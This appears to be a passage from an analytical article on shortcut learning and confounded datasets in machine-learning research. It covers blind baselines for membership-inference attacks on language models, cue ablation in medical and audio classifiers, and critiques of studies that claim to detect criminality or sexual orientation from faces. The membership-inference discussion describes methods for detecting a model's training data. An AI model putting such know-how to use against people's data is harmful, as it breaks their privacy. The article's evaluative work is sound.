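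The solvent and display tasks are more convincing. In the solvent task, the proxy model beat the simple baselines on every measure Jablonka tried. Even so, this baseline is not strictly blind, because the proxy model receives guesses about authorship that another model made from the chemistry, and those guesses can carry chemical information. If one group works mainly with zirconium, for example, a high probability for that group partly indicates that zirconium is present, which could affect stability. Using the papers' real authors and dates avoids this problem. Jablonka also did this for the display molecules, and the error was much the same.

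### Detecting training data without querying the model

A membership-inference attack is meant to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. People use such attacks to look for copyrighted material or to check whether a model was trained on a test's questions. The target property is a fact about the model, so a blind baseline is any method that never queries the model.

To evaluate an attack, researchers need some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that were not (non-members). For large language models, they have often had to assemble the two groups afterwards, from different places or periods. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight such test sets using simple methods, such as counting words, looking for dates, and picking out rare phrases that were more common among members.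 Some results in the table are AUCs. The others give the share of members that a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members. Random guessing would find the same 1% or 5% of members.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
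| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether a text mentions any date from 2023 or later was enough to find 52.3% of members. Other cues were harder to foresee. LAION-MI uses captions machine-translated into English for its non-members and deliberately matches the two groups, but stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces still appear almost only in members. Project Gutenberg at some point changed the links in its books' prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", which separated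 books added earlier from those added later.

The baselines' winning margins vary a lot, and three of the eight are under one percentage point, or 0.01 in AUC. When Das and colleagues kept authors from appearing in both the training and test data for BookMIA, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.803, below that of the best attack. The baselines also learned from labelled members and non-members, which many of the attacks do not use. These points weaken the claim that the attacks are worse than the baselines, but they do not weaken the main finding that the test sets allow a good score without any information from the model.

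Some researchers still use these test sets because they have few alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes sets with a known difference in dates, on the grounds that they are among the only ones available for OpenAI's closed models.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a cleaner test from open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts just before and just after any point in training differ only by chance. The test used a saved copy of a model from partway through training, with the texts just before that point as members and those just after it as non-members. On the Pythia models, the blind baselines had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks, which did query the models, had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513. This is good evidence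 that the older test sets made those attacks look effective. It does not show that membership inference is impossible, and the paper cites an attack that succeeds by training many models for comparison, which takes more computation.

They also describe how cleaning a test set can introduce a new cue. The builders of an earlier benchmark removed non-members that overlapped with the training data but did not treat the members the same way. A word-counting baseline then reached an AUC of 0.86 on some of the benchmark's subsets.

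*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a blind baseline to check a new benchmark. Members and non-members were matched on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and text quality. A word-counting classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, while the best attacks reached 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved the AUCs of some attacks by up to 0.42. The 0.68 seems to reflect real information from the model, but each type of text supplied only 113 to 1,040 members, so the word-counting classifier had little to learn from. Shi and colleagues also removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, which may have left the non-members with less stock wording. Stock wording is easy for a language model to predict whether or not it has seen the particular text.

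### When a high blind score does not explain the full model

As with source prediction, a high blind score does not show whether a particular model uses the shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that researchers have raised this question about natural language inference, where a model given both sentences may well use the premise even though the hypothesis alone would often be enough to predict the label.

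*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and names the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's builders inserted the errors themselves, and in 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Always choosing the last step with written reasoning is therefore 99.7% accurate on those logs. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%, while GPT-4.1, which had no training on those labels, scored 58.8%.

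Xu and Gao then filled in the later steps with plausible reasoning, so it no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 percentage points, while the trained models lost between 31 and 99, so only the trained models had relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped. This makes it more plausible that kinship networks, which learn from pairs with the same flaw, use the shared photograph. Dawson and colleagues think the networks probably do, but did not test any published ones for this.

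Two models can also get equal scores by being right on different cases. On another benchmark in the same study, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation each got 82 of 163 failures right, but only 36 of these were the same. If their successes were unrelated, about 82 × 82 / 163 = 41 would overlap, so the equal scores are no reason to think that GPT-4.1 used the same words as the classifier.

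Sometimes the label is the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks on which always blaming the last step is often right. In one benchmark, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive mistake in only 11.1% of failures. In most of the other failures, the labelled step was where the agent gave up. A model that did well on those cases would have learned the annotators' convention, because there was no decisive mistake to find.

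### Cues that appear only in combination

When a blind baseline fails, it rules out only the cues it could have used. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) makes this point about language inference, and the same applies to the kinship dataset KinFaceW-II. Each parent's picture appears there once with the right child and once with the wrong one, so a baseline given only the parent's face would score no better than chance. It would miss that the parent and the right child come from the same photograph, which can be detected only with both faces.

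Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem. They added one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two letters together determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | implied | neither | contradicted |
| **Premise has C** | contradicted | implied | neither |
| **Premise has E** | neither | contradicted | implied |

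Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither letter alone helps predict the label. If the examples consist only of these letters, a baseline given just the premise or just the hypothesis can do no better than chance, but a model given both can be right every time without understanding any language.

Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI data by giving the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model now solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered that the premise contradicted the hypothesis, probably because children near a camera in the training data were usually smiling. They count this as an artefact, since a person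 would not see a contradiction between a crying boy and a camera. This case is less clear than the code letters, because the noun does carry some of the premise's meaning.

A dataset designed to defeat blind baselines can still contain shortcuts. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of how a described scene continues, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple and partial-input classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model that received the full input, soon solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that the selection made the questions hard for those particular classifiers but may have left other superficial patterns in place.

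## Removing or replacing one cue at a time

Cue ablation tests whether a trained model relies on a suspected cue. A blind baseline can't show this, because it measures how well a model could score on a dataset without detecting the target property, not what a particular model does with the full input. To run the test, a researcher removes or replaces the cue in the test examples, leaves the target property intact, and measures how much the model's output changes. Larson and Leach did this when they blanked out the identification codes on scanned pages, as did Xu and Gao when they filled in the reasoning after an AI agent's error. The cue can also be a person's facial expression or a group of features inside a classifier of malicious prompts.

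### How to run the test

1. Name the cue and predict which way the score should move without it. If a hospital's marker makes a model more likely to answer "ill", covering the marker should lower the score.
2. Make a copy of each test example with the cue masked or replaced and the target property intact.
3. Make a control copy with a change of the same size and kind in a place that should not matter.
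4. Run the same trained model on all three versions.
5. Compare the scores example by example, separately for each label.

The effect of the cue is then

effect = average of (score of control copy − score of copy without the cue)

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray an illness score of 0.90. Covering the hospital's marker with a black square lowers the score to 0.60, while covering an empty corner with the same square lowers it to 0.85. Hiding the marker therefore accounts for 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 of the 0.30 drop, and the square itself accounts for the other 0.05.

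The control matters because masked inputs are unlike anything the model received in training, and its output can change for that reason alone. Repeating the test with a different filling, such as noise or a patch copied from nearby, also helps, because an effect that appears with one filling and not another may come from the filling.

Step 5 treats each label separately because effects can cancel. If hospital A's marker raises the illness score and hospital B's lowers it, covering all the markers may leave the average unchanged even though every score has moved. An effect can also leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold between the two answers.

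### Four ways to take a cue away

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | covers the cue in the test examples | whether this model responds to the cue |
| Swapping | replaces the cue with one typical of another label | which answer this model gives when cue and target disagree |
| Excluding | tests only on examples that never had the cue | how well this model does on such examples |
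| Retraining | removes the cue from all the data and trains a new model | how well a model can do without the cue |

Masking and swapping compare two versions of the same example, while excluding compares different examples, which may also differ in other ways. Retraining produces a different model, so it cannot show what the original relied on.

Replacing a cue suits object recognition, where the suspected cue is often the background. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) gives the example of a collection in which every dog was photographed outside against green grass. To test whether a model trained on it recognises dogs or grass, a researcher can cut out a dog and paste it into a picture of a living room. Pasting leaves hard edges and mismatched lighting, so the right comparison is with the same dog pasted onto a different picture of grass.

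A researcher can also add the cue to examples that lack it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Winkler and colleagues, who added skin markings to magnified photographs of skin lesions and found that this could reverse a network's answer. Or the researcher can keep the cue and change the target. Filippova and Ebert describe film-review classifiers that give a positive answer if a review contains the phrase "7 out of 10", even after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative.

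### Collapsed lungs without chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which then shows up on X-rays. A model can therefore find many cases by detecting the tube, but those patients have already been diagnosed.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested for this by excluding cases. They trained networks on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and tested them on CheXpert and a second collection, NIH-CXR14. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of pneumothorax images that showed a drain varied. The table gives average AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images.

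| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The middle row is close to the average of the other two, as it should be. AUC is an average over pairs of positive and negative examples, so if a share p of the positives have drains and the negatives stay the same,

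AUC = p × AUC(with drains) + (1 − p) × AUC(without drains)

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues were checking an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose model had an AUC of 0.94 on NIH images with chest drains and 0.77 on those without. The overall AUC therefore depends on how many patients in the test set had already been treated with a drain.

These results are good evidence that the overall AUC overstates how well the networks find untreated cases. They are weaker evidence that the networks respond to the drain itself, because doctors may be more likely to insert drains when a large part of the lung has collapsed, and a large collapse is easier to see. Painting the drain out of the same images, or adding X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, would separate the two explanations.

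### Applause without laughter

The same problem arises with background sounds. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, including applause and birdsong. For each target sound they built two training sets, one in which every target clip also contained the same second sound, such as laughter with the applause, and one in which no target clip did. They tested both models on target clips with and without the second sound. The scores average the recall (the share of clips correctly recognised) for the target and for everything else, so guessing gives 0.5.

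| Target and second sound | Second sound in training: tested with it → without it | No second sound in training: tested with it → without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 |

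The drop in the middle column was statistically significant for every pair except dogs and clocks, and Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the other four models had learned the shortcut. They attribute the drop to the missing sound alone, but the target clips with and without that sound are different recordings, and one group may be harder to classify.

The right-hand column helps to check this because those models could not have learned the shortcut. The bird model still scored 0.083 lower on clips without wind, so nearly half of the 0.176 drop in the middle column may reflect harder clips. For applause, the clips without laughter were easier for the model trained without it, so the drop of 0.075 may understate the shortcut's effect. The evidence is clearest for liquids, where the right-hand scores are equal and the middle-column score falls almost to chance. Each test set had only about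 50 target clips, so all these differences are rough.

### COVID-19 models given only the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni showed that a network could recognise the source of a COVID-19 X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. An obvious remedy is to hide everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tried this on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, sorted into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They trained one network to outline the lungs, discarded the rest of each image, and trained three kinds of classifier on the full images and, separately, on the lung-only images.

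| F1 score for COVID-19 | Full image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Scores for normal X-rays changed by no more than 0.01. Teixeira and colleagues argue that the lower COVID-19 scores are more realistic. They suspect the full-image models used text printed on the X-rays. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, and those machines label their images "AP Portable".

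This is plausible, but some of the fall may have occurred because the outlining network tended to leave out the part of the lungs that overlaps the heart, so the lung-only images lacked some of the tissue in which the disease could show. Because these are new models, the fall from 0.94 to 0.83 also does not measure how far the original VGG16 model relied on anything outside the lungs. Rerunning the original model with the printed text covered would have tested this directly.

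Removing the background also did not remove all information about the source. Teixeira and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to identify which collection each image came from. For the repository that supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, VGG16's F1 score fell from 0.89 on full images to 0.65 on lungs alone. For the largest collection, which had no COVID-19 cases, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining performance may come from signs of the disease itself, since most COVID-19 images came from one source and most normal images from another.

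### Planting a cue to check the test

An ablation that finds no effect is convincing only if the same procedure would have found an effect had there been one. To check this with a positive control, a researcher can plant a known cue in the training data, train a model on that data, and see whether the ablation detects the cue's effect.

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, planted cues in the data for classifiers that distinguish real human speech from spoofed (synthetic or converted) speech. In training, they altered every recording of one class, for example by adding noise, and left the other class alone. In testing, they altered either the same class or, to reverse the cue's link to the label, the opposite one.

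They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the classifier rejects real speech as often as it accepts spoofed speech. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means every answer is wrong. The figures below are for a Gaussian mixture model, the simplest of their three classifiers, which had an error rate of 7.92% on the unaltered recordings. The first figure in each cell is for models trained with the real speech altered, and the second is for models trained with the spoofed speech altered.

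| Alteration | Same class altered in the test | Opposite class altered in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00%, 0.00% | 99.99%, 97.85% |
| Added noise | 0.00%, 0.01% | 99.98%, 99.99% |
| Pauses replaced with complete silence | 2.40%, 0.57% | 81.67%, 90.53% |
| Coarser digital encoding | 0.41%, 0.38% | 78.79%, 82.02% |
| Changed loudness | 7.61%, 7.83% | 8.44%, 9.00% |

With MP3 compression as the cue, the same model appears perfect or almost always wrong, depending only on which test recordings are compressed. Reversing the cue gives a clearer result than removing it. If removal raises the error rate to 50%, the model may have depended on the cue, or the removal may have damaged the recordings. Damage alone should not raise the error rate much above 50%, so a rate near 100% means the model is relying on the cue.

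Loudness had little effect on this model, so not every difference between classes becomes a shortcut. The experiment does not show which cues the model used in the original recordings. Shim and colleagues altered every recording in a class, but most real cues appear in only some examples. A positive control is more informative if the planted cue is about as common and as noticeable as the suspected one.

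### What saliency maps can add

A saliency map, or heat map, weights each part of an input by its contribution to the model's answer. It can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, which ablation cannot do. But the many methods for computing these maps often give different results.

Filippova and Ebert compared four saliency methods on a language model, BERT, using a cue they had planted. They inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the film-review sentences used for training. When both words appeared, their order determined the label, but either word alone was uninformative. The trained model was right on 100% of test sentences containing the pair, while a model trained on the original sentences did no better than chance, so the first model must have used the planted words. A good saliency method should therefore rank those two words highest. The scores below give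 the share of top-ranked words that were planted.

| Saliency method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.31 |

Someone who used only Gradient × Input would usually have missed at least part of the shortcut. Gradient L2 is not always a safe choice either, since Filippova and Ebert found that a method that works well for one model may fail for another. LIME works by masking parts of the input, and its results also depended on which placeholder replaced the removed words. Black squares on X-rays cause the same problem.

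Bolaños and colleagues ran a similar test on their audio classifiers. They masked short stretches of each clip to find the moments that most affected the classifier's output, had six audio-language models describe those moments, and kept descriptions shared by at least three models. This exposed three of the four shortcuts, with "laughter" as the most widely shared description for the applause model. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, the method produced only "continuous sound". It also produced "beep" for applause, probably because the masking cut music off abruptly and created a beep-like sound that was not in the recording.

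Even an accurate map shows only where a model found its evidence. In Teixeira and colleagues' full-image models, the maps often highlighted printed text and, for some classes, almost ignored the lungs. Masking the text could confirm whether the models relied on it. The maps for the lung-only models centred mostly on the lungs, but the rest of those images was black, so there was little else to highlight. The lungs still carried enough information to identify the source, and a map that highlights them cannot show whether a model is using signs of disease or a hospital's typical brightness.

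### When one cue stands in for another

If removing a cue changes a model's results only slightly, this does not prove that the model ignores the cue. Suppose scans from hospitals A and B differ in both a printed marker and brightness. A model gives a scan one point for A's marker and one for A's brightness, and answers "ill" if the total is at least one. Removing the marker from one of A's scans lowers its total from two to one, so the answer is still "ill" even though the model uses the marker.

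| Change to a scan from A | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | ill |
| Marker covered | 1 | ill |
| Brightness corrected | 1 | ill |
| Both | 0 | healthy |

Changing either cue alone leaves every answer the same, although the model uses only the hospital. Here the points fall from 2 to 1, which would reveal the effect. If the model instead took the larger of the two values, even the points would stay the same. Researchers should therefore remove suspected cues together as well as one at a time. In the earlier example, where 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's were ill, removing both cues would cut accuracy from 90% to 50%.

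Retraining has the same weakness because the new model can learn whichever cue is left. Ablations, even in combination, also miss any cue that nobody has identified.

### Autism from photographs of the retina

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained neural networks to identify autistic children from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The 1,890 photographs came from 958 children and adolescents at one hospital in Seoul. Half were autistic and half were typically developing, matched by age and sex. On participants held out from training, the networks scored 1.00 on AUC, accuracy, sensitivity (the share of autistic participants identified) and specificity (the share of typically developing participants correctly identified as not autistic).

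Kim and colleagues then made heat maps of the image areas that mattered most to the networks and blacked out the least important areas, 5% of the image at a time. The AUC was still 1.00 with only 10% of the image left. That 10% contained the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and they concluded that the disc is crucial for telling the two groups apart.

This has some biological basis. Earlier studies found that a layer of nerve fibres in the retina is thinner in autistic people, and its thickness is correlated with the area of the optic disc. A previous machine-learning study with far fewer participants also reported a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91.

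The two groups' photographs were taken differently. The autistic participants came from the hospital's child psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The other group's photographs came from the ophthalmology department's records, dating from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these had panels showing details like age, sex and examination date, so Kim and colleagues cropped 10% from the top and bottom of all the images. This removed the panels, but it would not have removed any differences in camera, settings or file processing.

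*About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2024) notes, quoting the study, that staff photographed the autistic participants in a separate room set up for their comfort and the others in a general eye-examination room. The article argues that the networks detected this difference. The data are fully confounded, so a network that recognised only how a photograph was taken could also have scored 1.00.

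The erasing test does not establish whether the networks read the target property or the data source. Kim and colleagues did not report keeping a different 10% of each image as a control. If the groups' photographs differed in colour, sharpness or compression, a patch from almost anywhere might have been enough to tell them apart. They also did not report blacking out the optic disc and keeping the rest. The disc is usually the brightest part of a retinal photograph, so a heat map might highlight it because of a difference in exposure. The shape of the remaining patch could also have helped the networks classify the images, since it came from their response to the full image.

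The article's other argument is that the result is too good. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and miss some cases, so a real detector should have flagged at least one undiagnosed child in the comparison group. Kim and colleagues measured specificity only on the test set, which held 15% of the participants, including about 72 from the comparison group. They cite an estimate that 1 in 36 American children is autistic, so a random group of that size would include about two autistic children. But they excluded children with a known diagnosis, so the 72 may have included no autistic children, and the perfect score is suspicious but still possible.

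Kim and colleagues also trained networks to separate severe from milder autism. All the participants in this task were from the group recruited in 2022, so the difference between departments could not help. The AUC was 0.74 on one severity scale and 0.44, no better than chance, on another. Severity is probably harder to detect than autism, and these datasets were smaller, but we would expect a drop this large if the photography had made the first task easy.

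Kim and colleagues list the use of a single hospital as a limitation, but say it helped control for variation in how the photographs were taken. Since that variation coincided with the diagnosis, a difference in photography seems the more likely explanation for the perfect score. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism recommends repeating the study with everyone photographed in the room prepared for the autistic participants. A smaller experiment could test the existing networks by photographing some typically developing children in that room with the same equipment and checking whether the networks classify them as autistic.

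## Faces: expression, pose and camera

The expression, head angle, lighting and file processing in a photograph of a face all depend on who took the picture and why. If one group's photographs come from police files and another's from company websites, a classifier can tell the groups apart without using any lasting feature of the faces. This problem affects several claims that a classifier can detect criminality, sexual orientation, political views or autism from a photograph of a face.

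### Police photographs and web photographs

In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of classifier on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The 730 photographs of "criminals" came from the police: 330 showed wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The other 1,126 photographs came from the internet. The best classifier, a neural network, was 89.51% accurate, with an AUC of 0.954. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time. No source supplied photographs of both groups, so a classifier that recognised the source would have been right every time.

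Wu and Zhang tried to make the photographs comparable by cropping them to the face and upper neck, shrinking them to 80 by 80 pixels, converting them to greyscale, evening out the brightness and smoothing away compression noise. They then ran several checks.

When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%. They reasonably took this as evidence against overfitting, but random labels break the link with the data source as well as the link with criminality, so the check can't show which one the classifier used. Verma's fake-news models passed the same check.

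They also repeated the experiment with random noise added to every photograph to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 82.65% with light noise and 76.88% with heavier noise. The fall is hard to interpret because noise obscures faces as well as camera traces.

A better check used only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Three simpler classifiers were still 79% to 84% accurate. These positions contain no compression or sensor noise, so the classifiers must have used something else. However, landmarks move when a person smiles or tilts their head, and their apparent positions also depend on the camera's distance.

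Wu and Zhang took four casual photographs of each of ten male students and found that the classifiers' answers were consistent more than 83% of the time. They did not report how many of the students the classifiers called criminals, and a classifier that called all of them criminals would have been perfectly consistent.

### Criminal faces or unsmiling ones

Wu and Zhang found three facial measurements that differed between the groups. The table gives the averages after they rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1.

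| Measurement | "Criminals" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Angle between lines from the nose tip to the mouth corners | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West proposed a simple explanation for the first two in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for their university course on misleading uses of data. Smiling widens the angle by spreading the corners of the mouth, and it straightens the upper lip, so the measurements fit a difference in expression. People usually choose website photographs, but not identity photographs, to make a good impression.

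Wu and Zhang published three example photographs from each group. Bergstrom and West thought the three criminals seemed to be frowning or scowling and the others faintly smiling. They saw the same difference in the composite faces that Wu and Zhang made by averaging many photographs. They acknowledge that six examples may not represent the whole collection. Their explanation also does not cover the distance between the eyes, although that was the smallest of the three differences.

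In their reply, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017), Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling, but not for faint ones such as looking relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, but thought the non-criminals looked somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang suggested that the disagreement might be cultural. They also explained that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity portraits, while most of the non-criminals' pictures were taken by organisations such as law firms and estate agents for their websites.

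This reply amounts to conceding most of the objection. A man posing for his employer's website may well look more relaxed than he does in an identity photograph, whether or not he has a criminal record. It makes little difference whether we call the expression a smile. But neither side measured how accurately a classifier could sort the photographs by expression alone, so we do not know how much of the 89.51% accuracy expression explains.

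Photographing everyone the same way would still leave a problem with the labels. Bergstrom and West note that unattractive defendants seem more likely to be convicted in American jury trials, so a classifier could learn the features that make conviction more likely. In *When Machine Learning is Facially Invalid*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale adds that prison itself may age people, change their usual expressions or leave them with broken noses. Wu and Zhang accepted that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". They also had no data on the men's social and economic status, and expected accuracy to fall if they controlled for it.

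They opposed any practical use of the classifier, partly because most people are not criminals. Using a crime rate of 0.36%, they calculated that a man whom the classifier flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

Here 0.89 is the share of criminals that the classifier flags, and 0.07 is the share of non-criminals it flags. Both figures come from the confounded photographs, so even the 4.39% result depends on the assumption that the classifier detects criminality at all.

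### Mugshots and ordinary portraits

In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported a higher accuracy, 97%, using 5,000 mugshots from a collection published by NIST, the US standards agency, and 5,000 faces from five other collections. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) lists the differences between the two sets of photos that coincided exactly with the labels.

| | "Criminal" images | "Non-criminal" images |
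|---|---|---|
| Origin | one collection of mugshots | five other collections |
| Subject of the digital photograph | a printed photograph | a living person |
| Camera | one model, the Kodak MegaPixel1 | various |
| Original file format | PNG, which preserves every pixel | JPG, which discards some detail |
| Colour | greyscale from the start | colour, which Hashemi and Hall converted to greyscale |

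Hashemi and Hall cropped every picture to the face and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels, but that may not remove traces of the camera, the printing or the file format. The groups also differed in sex, with 204 women among the criminal images and 1,273 among the others. Labelling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been about 61% accurate. Mugshots are poor evidence of guilt, since American police take them after an arrest and before any trial.

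Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the two groups' pictures came from different sources, but thought this might have only "slightly contributed" to the result. They later retracted the paper because they had not sought approval from an ethics committee. The retraction notice does not mention the differences between the images.

Bowyer and colleagues showed that a fairly simple classifier can easily separate such collections. They took 1,721 of the NIST mugshots and the same number of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of ordinary photographs from the web. They summarised each image by the directions of its edges and trained a support vector machine on 60% of the images. It identified which collection the remaining images came from with 95.86% accuracy.

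Bowyer and colleagues then applied the classifier to 689 greyscale, resized portraits from FERET, a third collection. It labelled 63% of the people "criminal". The researchers had no data on these people's criminal histories, but expected that few or none had convictions.

Because FERET is a test set of presumed negatives, it measures false alarms. On the original test, the classifier flagged at most about 8% of the ordinary photographs, assuming every mistake was a false alarm. On FERET it flagged 63%, so its low false-alarm rate did not carry over to new pictures. A few undetected criminals among the 689 could not account for the difference.

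The test included no known criminals, so it cannot measure how many criminals the classifier would catch, or its AUC. In principle, a classifier could rank every criminal above every innocent person and still flag 63% of innocent people, if the new camera raised everyone's score. A low false-alarm rate would not have ruled out a classifier that recognised only the type of picture. If the FERET photographs had looked more like the web photographs than the mugshots, such a classifier would have flagged almost nobody. The experiment tested Bowyer and colleagues' own classifier, so it shows that Hashemi and Hall's result can be explained without criminal features, but not how their network worked.

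### A publication rule and two better designs

Bowyer and colleagues proposed that journals reject any paper that claims to predict labels from images if the images for different labels come from entirely different sources. The rule would exclude both criminality studies. They say it would also exclude work on the kinship photographs, where only the related pairs came from a single picture.

The rule is easy to apply because a reviewer needs only a description of the data. But it detects only fully confounded data, so the earlier example of two hospitals that each supplied both ill and healthy patients would pass. The result also depends on what counts as a source. The retinal autism study passes if the source is the hospital and fails if it is the department.

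For researchers who still want to study criminality, Bowyer and colleagues suggested two designs. One compares identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. The other pairs a person who has a record with the most similar-looking person without one in the same group photograph, such as a team picture. They also recommended keeping the test data secret and limiting the number of attempts, so that researchers could not keep adjusting a classifier until it scored well.

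The group photograph is the better control for source, since both people share a camera, a file and an occasion. They may still differ in expression or in where they stood. Twins share most of their inborn facial structure, so the twin design would remove most of the differences a classifier should detect under a "born criminal" theory. A classifier that succeeded on twins would probably be using acquired differences or differences between their photographs, so the twins' photographs would also need to come from one source.

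Bowyer and colleagues think no design can make the general project work, because the label "criminal" makes little sense. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals. Changing the label partway through assumes that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted alters the face. Changes in the law, such as those on marijuana in many American states, can also change who counts as a criminal without changing anyone's face.

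The same confound between group and photo source has affected research on human judgement. Bowyer and colleagues describe a study by Valla and others in which people seemed able to tell criminals from non-criminals, but the criminals appeared in mugshots and the others in photographs of students on a campus. In a later study that took both groups from the same source, people still did better than chance, but their accuracy was low.

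### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Studies of sexual orientation are harder to dismiss. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. Each cropped face was run through a network already trained to recognise individuals, and a simple classifier was trained on the network's features. The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.54.

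They also tested the shape of the face alone, using only the positions of facial landmarks. With five photographs per person, the AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. They argued that grooming was unlikely to explain this, since people cannot easily alter the outline of their face. They also argued that the differences fitted a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth.

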